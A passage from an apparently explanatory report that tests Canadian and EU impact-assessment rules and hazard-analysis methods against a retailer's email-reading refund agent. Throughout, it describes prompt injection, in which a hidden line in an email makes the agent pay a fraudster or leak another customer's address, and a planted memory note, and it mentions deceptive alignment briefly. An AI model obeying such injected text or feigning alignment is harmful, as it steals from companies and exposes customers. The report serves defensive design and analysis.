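| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Outside reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
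| Explanation to clients | General, published | With every denial | With every denial | With every denial |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Recovery plans | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its consultation draft for the amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at the top two levels. It also proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II, and that people be able to override those systems' decisions. The Secretariat's current page still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

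Under the 2023 text, the single mitigation point in the example removes the requirements for a human decision in every case, for recovery plans and for the deputy head's approval.

### Changing the level without changing the system

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the full wording of the questions, but not the points for each answer. Many of the mitigation questions are about paperwork and procedure. For instance, officials must state whether they have a documented process for testing datasets for bias, whether that process is public, and whether staff are trained on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

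Suppose the refund agent has a raw score of 88 and a mitigation score of 58. The retailer then publishes its testing process, trains its staff and consults some customers. If those steps raise the mitigation score by four points, the agent moves from Level III to Level II. The steps are worth taking, but a single model still reads strangers' emails and can call the payment tool, and the agent is now allowed to pay refunds without human approval.

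At the design stage, many questions begin with "Will you", so a team can earn points for plans it hasn't yet carried out. The Secretariat addresses this with a second assessment before launch, which checks the answers against the system as built. A team can also reach the threshold without consulting anyone, because the de-risking questions alone are worth up to 67 points.

On the risk side, the answers that could change the level with the same architecture include:

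- who developed the system, and whether the department has assigned accountability for it
- whether the project is under intense public scrutiny
- what share of clients the system will handle
- how severe the team thinks the effects will be

Some of these answers should affect the score, since an agent that handles every refund can do more damage than one that handles a tenth of them. The severity ratings are more troublesome because the team chooses them itself, using the same four-step scale for six questions in the impact section, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". One assessor may rate the loss of 60 euros as little impact, while another thinks of customers on low incomes and chooses moderate.

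The Secretariat tells teams that don't know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it has the opposite effect on risk questions, where a team that hasn't found out how long a wrong decision could affect people scores lower than one that knows the effects last for years. Some questions have an "unsure" option, but most do not.

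The score is also insensitive to design changes that reduce risk. In the redesign from the first section, a quarantined model reads the email and passes on only an order number and a reason. Both versions could attract fraud, analyse unstructured text and connect to other IT systems, so the retailer would answer the questions on those subjects the same way. It could also claim for both versions that it had built in security from the concept stage.

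The redesigned agent would do worse on the questionnaire item about whether the system bases its decision on all the information the client provided. The first version can do this because its model reads the entire email. The redesigned agent deliberately discards most of the email, so it may lose mitigation points even though its design is safer.

However, the question belongs there because fair procedure normally includes considering what a person has to say. A customer with an unusual story deserves more of a hearing than a payment tool can safely give. The retailer could satisfy both concerns by sending such emails to staff, although this would make the queue longer.

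Peer review may catch risks that the score misses. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts check the questionnaire's answers and the supporting documents, which can include source code and the architecture design. They also check that a security assessment is complete. If they find discrepancies in the answers, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. A reviewer who knew about prompt injection would probably spot the path from the email to the payment tool in a diagram of the first version. But the guide doesn't name security among its examples of technical expertise, and a Level I project has no peer review.

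Departments must repeat the assessment when a system's scope or functionality changes. The scope guide includes upgraded analytical capabilities and a different client population among these changes, but excludes routine maintenance and security patches. Replacing the refund agent's model would probably count. It is less clear whether opening its network access to the whole internet would count, because that would greatly increase the damage an attacker could do without affecting how the agent normally decides claims.

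### Three assessments without a binding score

Other public bodies have published impact assessments that rely less on a numerical score. In July 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI). It is a voluntary self-assessment with questions on seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. The web version gives users recommendations and a diagram of how well they think they meet each requirement. Several questions are useful to engineers, such as whether there is a safe way to abort an operation and where an attacker could get in. The list doesn't specify how to build an abort mechanism or keep attackers out, and it predates the term "prompt injection".

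ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, can help a company with the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It covers when to do an assessment, who should take part and what to record, and includes a template. The finished assessment describes the system, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, the people it affects, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures taken in response.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as a methodology for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors analyse the context, consult the people affected, rate the possible impacts and write a mitigation plan, then review all of this as circumstances change. The ratings take account of how many people a harm would affect and whether it is reversible. The main output is the mitigation plan, which includes ways for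 people to obtain a remedy. The context analysis can also end with a decision to abandon the project.

For the refund agent, all three would probably reveal the wrongful refusals and the lack of an appeal, but none would specify how many models the retailer should use.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to the provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A retailer that built its own agent would be both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its work.

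The provider must repeat the usual steps of a risk assessment throughout the system's life, looking for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also assess any further risks that monitoring reveals after release. If most successful appeals against the refund agent's decisions came from customers writing in a second language, the provider would have to act on that finding.

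The chain in the first section used the wording of Article 9 to describe a fraudulent payment, but theft from the retailer isn't on the article's list of risks. Read strictly, the article covers the attack only if it harms someone's health, safety or rights, as it would if the hidden line made the agent look up another customer's order and send the address to the attacker. Article 15, which sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, deals more directly with outsiders who manipulate a system.

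Article 9's order of preference gives engineers a fairly clear answer for the stolen address. Design comes first, so the provider should separate the model that reads emails from the tools if this is technically feasible. A filter comes second, and information and training for staff come third. A provider that relied on a filter alone would have to argue that separation wasn't feasible, which is difficult when Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have published several patterns for it. There is some room for argument, because the article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information.

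The ranking is less helpful with the wrongful refusals. No design guarantees that a model will interpret every badly written email correctly. The provider could refer doubtful claims to staff, have the agent send the customer a follow-up question, or accept more fraud, but each option has drawbacks, and the article doesn't rank them.

Article 9 requires residual risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but it doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides. In practice the provider decides, and also carries out the conformity assessment for most kinds of high-risk system, although authorities can challenge the result later.

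The provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. Suppose the retailer keeps the tolerance from the previous section, at most one wrongful refusal in 200 valid claims. A test of 600 valid claims with no wrongful refusals would support this with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the 300 injected emails, since 0.995^600 is about 5%. If the criterion allows one wrongful refusal, the test needs about 950 claims.

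An average could still hide problems for the group at risk. If one claim in ten is badly written, a test with 600 claims includes only 60 badly written ones, and a clean run on 60 can't rule out a refusal rate of nearly 5% for those customers. The provider would need to test about 600 badly written claims to support the same promise to them. Article 9 requires thresholds appropriate to the system's purpose but doesn't require one for each group, so an engineer has to know that the average is misleading.

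### Who assesses fundamental rights under Article 27

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, when they use systems listed as high-risk in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat these two uses separately from decisions about public benefits, another use on the list.

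In the assessment, the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they face. It also describes the human oversight and what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The Act requires the EU's AI Office to provide a template questionnaire.

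An ordinary retailer would not have to do an impact assessment under Article 27 even if its refund agent counted as high-risk, but a city that used a similar agent to decide housing benefit claims would. If the retailer offered payment by instalments and used an AI system to score customers' credit, it would need an assessment for that system. The refund agent's fraud check would not create the same duty, because the Act excludes the detection of financial fraud from the credit-scoring category.

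Article 27 gives the engineers a list of affected people and a description of oversight, but no test. The Act assigns different assessments to the provider, who normally knows the architecture, and the deployer, who normally knows the people. If the retailer fills both roles, one team can do both assessments.

### New dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties don't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

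| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as those for employment, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices or machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives both dates for the first group, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records the postponement to August 2028. Several papers and a document the Council of the EU circulated in 2025 give the old dates, so timetables written before July 2026 are worth checking. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause, because many of the Act's other requirements keep their original dates.

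A high-risk system placed on the market before the Act's duties for it take effect is largely exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls this a grace period. The exemption could discourage useful redesigns. For example, a provider whose system is built around a single model might postpone splitting that model in two, because the change could bring the whole system under the new duties.

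The duties were delayed mainly because technical standards were lacking. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act's high-risk requirements, and they missed their original 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, but legislators chose fixed dates instead.

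These are to become harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published the reference of such a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it has its system presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Adoption by CEN and CENELEC alone does not create this presumption, so a company does not get it for Article 9 just by following the European version of ISO/IEC 42001.

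The risk-management standard has not reached that stage. CEN and CENELEC still have to address the comments from the public enquiry and approve a final text before the Commission can publish the reference. Providers of Annex III systems will therefore have less than a year to work with the finished standard before their duties begin. It may give them less guidance than they hope, since the draft leaves the provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The planned standards on cybersecurity, logging and human oversight could be more useful for the refund agent's open decisions.

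### The refund agent under both

The table treats the retailer as if it were a Canadian department and as if its agent were a high-risk system in the EU.

| Decision | Canada's assessment | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What each tool may do | Leaves out | Raises |
| 2. Whether email text can influence payments | Leaves out | Raises, with separation preferred to a filter |
| 3. When a person must approve | Settles at Levels III and IV | Leaves out |
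| 4. What goes into the log | Settles that decisions go in, raises further contents | Leaves out |
| 5. How to undo an action | Raises, for the customer only | Leaves out |
| 6. What the system can reach on the network | Raises | Raises |

Canada's directive is clearest on when a person must approve a decision. At Level III a person would have to decide every claim, even one for ten euros, so the 200-euro limit would no longer serve a purpose. At Level II the retailer could keep the limit or remove it. The directive has no intermediate requirement, such as approval for claims above a certain amount or after a customer's third claim in a month.

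The questionnaire is more specific about logging than the ISO/IEC 42001 control in the previous section. Its questions cover whether the audit trail records every decision, the exact version of the system that made it, the authorised decision-maker and any human override. A retailer that wanted the points would build most of a useful log, but it might still omit the arguments of each tool call.

The question on network access is whether the information stays within a closed system with no outside connections. The refund agent needs its mail server and payment provider, so the team answers no whether the agent can reach only those two services or the entire internet. The team has to think about connections to answer the question, but it gets no credit for restricting them.

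Article 9 requires a provider to consider a design decision only after the provider has identified a risk to health, safety or rights that depends on it. In our example, the provider must consider what the lookup tool can open, whether email text can steer it and where the agent can send data only if the stolen address is on its list of risks. The Article 9 column has blanks partly because the Act covers some subjects in other articles. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which deployers must generally keep for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can override or reverse its output and stop it.

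### What impact assessments can catch

Judging impact assessments by six engineering decisions understates their value. Their most useful questions come before the architecture is chosen, and engineers who start from a given design may never ask them.

Canadian teams have to state whether they considered alternatives to automation, and what would happen if they didn't deploy the system. For the refund agent, these questions could lead to a web form where logged-in customers select an order and pick a reason from a menu. Ordinary code could then process most claims. The form removes the email and the hidden line of text in it, and is easier for customers who write the local language badly. An engineer asked to secure the email agent might build an excellent quarantined model without noticing that most customers didn't need to write an email.

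Legal checks can also settle engineering decisions. The Secretariat requires teams to consult legal services from the concept stage. In the EU, a lawyer would point out that consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so a design that requires a reason from a fixed list needs an entry for "none". The Consumer Rights Directive also requires the trader to refund these purchases through the original means of payment, unless the customer expressly agrees to another method. This rule supports the restriction on the payment tool that keeps money out of an attacker's account, and the retailer could find the rule without knowing about prompt injection.

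Consultation can uncover harms that aren't visible in the code. Customers who give up after a refusal don't appear in the appeals data, and an accuracy test on past claims will miss people who never complained. The questionnaire covers whether the team will consult the clients the system affects most, and whether there is a process for challenging a decision. Outsiders can also compare a department's published answers with their own experience.

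These benefits depend on timing and on who does the work. The Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in several fields, and it schedules the first assessment at the start of design, when the retailer could drop the email agent with little loss. After launch, choosing an alternative would mean throwing away a working system. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Canadian officials in charge of the assessment call it a work in progress. The questionnaire already covers fraud, unstructured data and connections to other systems, so a question about which outside text can reach a tool that takes actions would be a small addition.

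## Hazard analysis and threat modelling

Safety and security engineers have methods, some decades old, that start from a system's design instead of a policy or questionnaire. An analyst takes a description of the system's parts and connections and works out how they could lead to harm. Four of these methods suit the refund agent. The design studied here is the agent's first version, which uses a single model.

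### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists every component, the ways it could fail and what each failure would lead to. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as bottom-up, because the team starts with the parts and works up to the consequences. The team then rates each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from one to ten, and multiplies the three ratings. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice.

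Two rows for the refund agent could look like this, with invented ratings:

| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Times out after paying, so the agent pays again | Customer gets the refund twice | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Model | Misreads a valid but badly written claim | Customer loses the refund | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 |

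The accounts department would find a double payment at the end of the month, so double payments get a low detection rating. Nobody at the retailer notices when a customer gives up after a refusal, so refusals get a high rating and rank well above double payments.

Engineers can derive a control and a test from the first row. If every refund carries a unique reference, the payment provider can ignore repeats. Testers can make a dummy payment service time out on 100 refunds and check that each customer receives the money once. The control might reduce the occurrence rating to one and the product to six.

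The refusals are harder to fix. A link for appeals might bring the detection rating down from eight to four, which halves the product to 120, although the model would turn away as many valid claims as before. (Multiplied ratings have other flaws, which controlled tests have exposed.)

Prompt injection fits an FMEA table badly because no component breaks. When the hidden line in an email works, the mail program delivers the message, the model follows the instruction, and the payment tool makes the payment the model requested. The team can still enter "obeys text in an email" as a failure of the model, but only if somebody already knows about the attack. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against FMEA for a similar reason, considering it less suited to risks that come from how components interact.

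*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI and calls the result AI-FMEA. It also covers failures in data, human processes and governance, such as unclear escalation paths, and adds failures of planning and action for agents. It pairs each failure with typical causes, observable signals and controls. The signals help engineers decide what to log. For example, the retailer could record the language of each email and watch whether refusals rise for one group.

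The ratings remain weak where nobody has failure data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't. The severity is catastrophic, the occurrence "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection extremely low. A team could defend scoring "low but non-zero" as a two or a four, and the four would double the product of the three ratings. According to the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), language models speed up writing the table, but their ratings are inconsistent and people have to check them.

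### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person, a program or a language model, and it can issue a dangerous command even when every part of the system works as specified. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four steps.

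Analysts first name the losses that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. With the refund agent, the retailer could pay money it doesn't owe, a customer could fail to get money they are owed, or a stranger could obtain a customer's data. The analysts then identify hazards, which STPA defines as system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This definition is narrower than the ISO/IEC one. One hazard for the refund agent is that a payment leaves the company with no matching order record.

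Next, they draw the control structure. A manager sets the refund policy and the 200-euro limit, the model sends commands to the lookup and payment tools, and staff decide larger claims. Order records, payment confirmations and complaints carry information back up.

In the third step, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to pay a refund, the result might be:

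| How the command is unsafe | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Missing | The model doesn't pay a valid claim |
| Present but harmful | The model pays an amount or an account that the order record doesn't support |
| Badly timed or out of order | The model pays before it has looked up the order |
| Wrong duration | The payment tool still accepts commands for a claim after staff have closed it |

The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. Why would the model pay the wrong account? Its only information about the account is the email, and the person who wrote the email may be the one who wants the money. Nothing else in the control structure tells the model whose account it is. This scenario leads to a design constraint:

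*The payment step must take the amount and the destination from the order record, and must accept neither from a model that has read an email.*

Engineers can trace the constraint back through the scenario, the unsafe command and the hazard to the retailer's loss. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes this kind of trace as the justification for each requirement. Engineers can also trace the constraint forward to the first section's test with 300 injected emails, which checks exactly these two values.

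The result is nearly the same as the design-pattern control in the first section, but the analysts reached it without knowing about prompt injection. The control also stops the model from sending money to an account number that an honest customer mistyped. Lies about damaged parcels need a separate scenario. Missing payments need one too, because customers who give up don't tell the retailer. The constraint there might be that every refusal must offer a review by a person.

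### From constraints to enforced rules

Adding a constraint to the model's instructions does not enforce it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules for a separate program that would check every tool call before it runs. The paper's example involves no attacker. An agent that resolves calendar conflicts moves a meeting that clashes with a user's medical appointment and reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues.

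Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers. For the refund agent, they could be:

| Tier | Rule |
|---|---|
| Block | No amount or account number from an email may reach the payment tool |
| Require | An order lookup comes before every payment, and a log entry after it |
| Allow | The first refund on an order goes through if it is for 200 euros or less and returns to the card that paid |
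| Confirm | A member of staff approves any other refund, such as a customer's third in a month |

To apply such rules, the checking program needs a record of where data came from. Doshi and colleagues therefore want every tool to carry labels for what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

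Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system so that software can search all its possible sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were in place. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants under the rules. This is strong evidence about the rules, but the test used a simplified description of an agent. They still plan to build the checking program, and a wrong label would defeat it. They also limit their claim to agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that does everything. The refund agent's task is narrow enough for the claim to apply.

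The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments to NIST on agent security. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all argue for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Another filing cites adaptive attacks that got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time.

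### STPA on advanced AI

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents that work inside a company developing frontier AI. They had no access to such a company, so they reconstructed a generic one from public documents. One of the eight hazards they list is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.

System-theoretic early concept analysis, a related method for finding missing controllers and missing feedback in documents, produced about 50 findings. The public documents named someone who could expand a deployment, but nobody with the authority to shrink it or to pause or restrict an agent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have such people and not mention them. The retailer probably knows who may raise the 200-euro limit but may not know who can lower it on a Sunday night. It can easily check itself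 for this gap.

Carlucci and colleagues also compared a 30-minute monitoring delay with how fast agents act. If the refund agent settled a claim every ten seconds, it could make 180 payments, worth up to 36,000 euros, before the monitor reacted. A one-day hold on payments would cover that delay, so this kind of analysis also helps with the fifth decision, on how to undo an action.

The analysts in that study drew the system boundary at the edge of the company, but STPA users can draw it further out. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies the method to algorithms in the public sector. In one scenario, a citizen loses eligibility for benefits because a model makes an error, its logic is opaque, officials trust it too much, and nobody steps in. This resembles the problem facing the city with the housing benefit agent in the previous section.

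*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards included model calls that never reach the log and results that carry the wrong model version. The refund agent's log could have both defects, and either would make a bad payment harder to investigate.

STPA's results depend heavily on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources, and they present their own findings as one defensible application of the method. An analyst who left the order record out of the refund agent's control structure might miss the payment constraint.

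### Threat modelling

Threat modellers assume that somebody is trying to make the system fail. They diagram how data flows through the system and mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that should be trusted to different degrees. Then they look for possible attacks at each boundary.

| Flow | What it carries | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to model, through the mail program | Text that anyone can write | Hidden instructions |
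| Model to lookup tool | An order number | A request for another customer's order |
| Model to payment tool | Order number, amount, account | A payment to the fraudster |
| Model to customer | A reply | Another customer's address in the text |

The drawing shows that the first version is flawed because the retailer's policy and the email share a prompt, with no boundary between them inside the model. The nearest place to put a boundary is where output leaves the model, so engineers have to treat every tool call as if the customer had written it. In effect, the retailer has given its customers a payment form that lets them enter any account number, which few engineers would allow.

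Many teams check each flow against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation means denying an action. For example, a customer may deny asking for a refund, which is another reason to log the original email. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) sorts threats to agents both by STRIDE and by five domains of its own, so that security teams can add these threats to their existing process.

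Teams don't have to invent every attack. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of known tactics and techniques against AI systems. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025), researchers went through the tactics and recorded which layer of their own security framework would disrupt, detect or respond to each. The retailer could do the same with its components. Under reconnaissance, a fraudster might send harmless complaints to learn which reasons the agent accepts, and nothing in the first version would notice. Under exfiltration, the team would look at the agent's internet access. A tactic with no matching control is a gap. A match is weaker evidence, since it records an opinion that a control would help, and the researchers call their own mapping preliminary. (Other groups have turned ATLAS entries into executable rules.)

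The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, issued a guide to agentic threats in February 2025. According to *MATRA* (2026), which presents a method for modelling an agent's attack surface, the guide covers an agent's design, memory, planning and autonomy, tool use, and deployment and operations. OWASP later published a top ten for agentic applications. The memory category is a useful warning for the retailer, whose refund agent currently keeps nothing from one email to the next. If the engineers later let it store notes about customers, the fraudster could send an email that plants the note "identity verified" and use it weeks later.

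MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, and the team looks for threats within each layer and between them. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) applies it to agents that communicate through Google's A2A protocol. The lowest layer covers the foundation models, and there the retailer might list the risk that a supplier changes the model without notice. Other layers cover the data, the infrastructure and the monitoring. A team preoccupied with prompt injection could forget that an attacker can steal the payment credentials from a server without fooling the model. A team with a single agent has less to do in the layer for interactions with other agents.

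Critics say these catalogues are poor at showing how attacks combine. *ATAG* (2025) finds that OWASP's older list for language models doesn't sufficiently cover the compounded risks of reasoning, memory and tools, and proposes attack graphs, which show how one step enables the next. The address theft in the previous section combined two steps that are normal on their own, looking up an order and replying to a customer. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds that ATLAS and OWASP's list have limited coverage of agents and of the system's life cycle, though Cisco was introducing its own framework, and OWASP's agentic guides answer part of this criticism.

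### NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of SP 2400-102e2026, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes mitigations and includes a glossary.

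The 2025 edition concentrated on predictive and generative AI, according to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*. The new draft focuses on agents, and NIST (2026) highlights a separate index of agentic attacks that allows "fine-grain referencing". The draft uses "SI" in place of "AI", but it isn't limited to exotic systems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines SI agents as systems that can receive information and autonomously carry out actions towards a goal, which includes the refund agent.

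For an engineer, the main benefit is a shared name for each attack. The retailer's risk register, its test plan and its supplier's security report could all cite the same entry. Today, one might use "prompt injection" and another "input manipulation" for the same attack. Describing the attacker's capabilities and knowledge also helps engineers plan tests. The fraudster in our example can send any number of emails and read the replies, but can't see the company's instructions or change the model. Testers who gave themselves less freedom than the fraudster has would overstate the agent's security.

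The draft provides a vocabulary intended to inform later standards and practice guides. A team still has to diagram its own system and decide which attacks apply.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment developed in aerospace and nuclear power. For a nuclear plant, analysts estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage the reactor core, and can do so by combining the failure rates of the parts where these are known.

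*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that this arithmetic doesn't apply directly to AI. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour may change with fine-tuning or a new release. A model may also fail in ways its designers never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use broad bands instead of precise probabilities, and they have built a spreadsheet workbook for their method.

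Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its access to the outside world and the areas of life it could affect. For each entry, they look for harms the system could cause by being too capable as well as by making mistakes. They then describe how that feature of the system could lead to a harm, working forwards from the system, backwards from the harm, or both.

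The assessors rate the harm on six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. They estimate the likelihood of each step, given the steps before it, and combine the estimates. In simplified form:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The result falls into one of nine likelihood bands. The top band covers odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom band covers odds longer than one in a trillion. A fixed table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from zero to nine, and a report card shows the highest level found in each group.

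The numbers can come from tests, red teaming and operational monitoring, where such data exist. Otherwise, assessors compare the scenario with reference examples or use expert judgement, which is the usual basis for steps that happen in society rather than in the system. Team members make separate estimates, compare their reasoning where they disagree, and keep the highest estimate that remains. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it probably also leads large teams to report higher risks than small ones, since the highest of ten estimates tends to exceed the highest of two.

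For the refund agent, the method works best before it applies the bands. Suppose fraudsters send 50 injected emails a month, or 600 a year. The model follows the injected instructions in 19.6% of them, the rate from the INFUSE benchmark in the first section, and staff cancel half of the bad payments during a one-day hold. Each email then has a 0.196 × 0.5 = 9.8% chance of ending in a theft, which makes about 59 thefts a year. For the redesigned agent, the clean test on 300 emails supports an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of following injected instructions, so the retailer should expect at most 600 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3 thefts a year.

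A design with three expected thefts a year still has about a 95% chance of at least one. Both designs could therefore fall in the top likelihood band, and both would be near the bottom of a severity scale that goes up to global catastrophe, so a nearly twentyfold improvement might not show on the report card. Wisakanto and colleagues designed the bands for rare disasters and deliberately chose breadth over depth, so a retailer should keep the underlying estimates and ignore the final score.

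Researchers disagree about whether the method works for rare disasters. Carlucci and colleagues rejected quantitative models for loss of control over AI because there are no catastrophic precedents to count, no accepted way to divide the pathway into measurable steps, and no mature tests of a model's tendency to cause such an event. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that data are scarce, but argue that written estimates in broad bands at least let others see and challenge the assumptions. This is a fair argument for documenting the estimates, but it gives less reason to trust them. The workbook was also still an alpha version in initial user testing, with studies of its consistency left for later.

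### What each method settles

The table uses the constraint, rules and diagrams developed above.

| Decision | FMEA | STPA | Threat modelling | Probabilistic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What each tool may do | Raises | Settles for the payment tool | Raises | Raises |
| 2. Whether email text can influence payments | Leaves out, unless the team knows the attack | Settles for amount and destination | Raises, and shows where to separate | Raises |
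| 3. When a person must approve | Leaves out | Raises | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| 4. What goes into the log | Raises | Raises | Raises | Leaves out |
| 5. How to undo an action | Raises | Raises | Leaves out | Raises |
| 6. What the system can reach on the network | Leaves out | Raises | Settles | Leaves out |

Engineers can use threat modelling to set the agent's network access, because the finished diagram shows every connection the agent needs and they can block the rest. None of the methods produces the 200-euro limit, which depends on how much the retailer is willing to lose.

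FMEA is the easiest to start, since a team that knows its components can fill in a first table in a workshop. Threat modelling also starts quickly, but the result depends on having someone who knows how attackers work, and the catalogues only partly make up for not having one. The workbook for probabilistic assessment has shallow and deep versions, but a thorough assessment needs people who understand the model, the field it is used in and how harm spreads through society. Few retailers employ such people.

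STPA takes the most work of the three methods that produce engineering requirements. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is little effort for a company of Google's size. The retailer might reasonably analyse only the payment command, and Mylius notes that teams can apply the method step by step, starting with the worst losses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies cost, rather than value, as the main obstacle to wider use. The interview studies cover how developers react to FMEA and STPA in practice.

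Harm to society is hard to see from a diagram of one system. If a thousand retailers buy the same model, customers who write badly may be denied refunds at all of them, even though each retailer sees only a few complaints. FMEA and threat modelling offer little help in finding such harms. Wisakanto and colleagues include prompts for them, such as small harms that accumulate and systems that share a fault. The STPA study of public algorithms covered harm to individual citizens, but the analysts had to draw the system boundary widely enough to include them.

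The methods also differ in how much they depend on knowing the model's error rate. FMEA and probabilistic assessment need the rate at which the model will misread emails or obey hidden text, which nobody knows for a new model. The payment constraint does not need that rate, because it holds however often the model is wrong. No such constraint covers wrongful refusals, so the retailer has to measure how often they occur.

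All four methods describe the system as it was on the day of the analysis. When the supplier updates the model, the occurrence ratings and likelihood estimates go out of date, but the payment constraint still holds. When an engineer adds a tool that issues vouchers, the constraint no longer covers every way of giving away money, and the team has to redraw the control structure and the data flows. NIST (2026) extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI in a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating instead of a single check before release.

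People also change how they work. Carlucci and colleagues' third method, functional resonance analysis, examines how ordinary variations in daily work can weaken a safeguard without any single failure. At the retailer, staff who approve a few refunds a day may read every email. After a busy Christmas, they may approve 200 a day from the subject line, even though neither the software nor the written procedure has changed since the team analysed them.

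## Studies that compare the texts of frameworks

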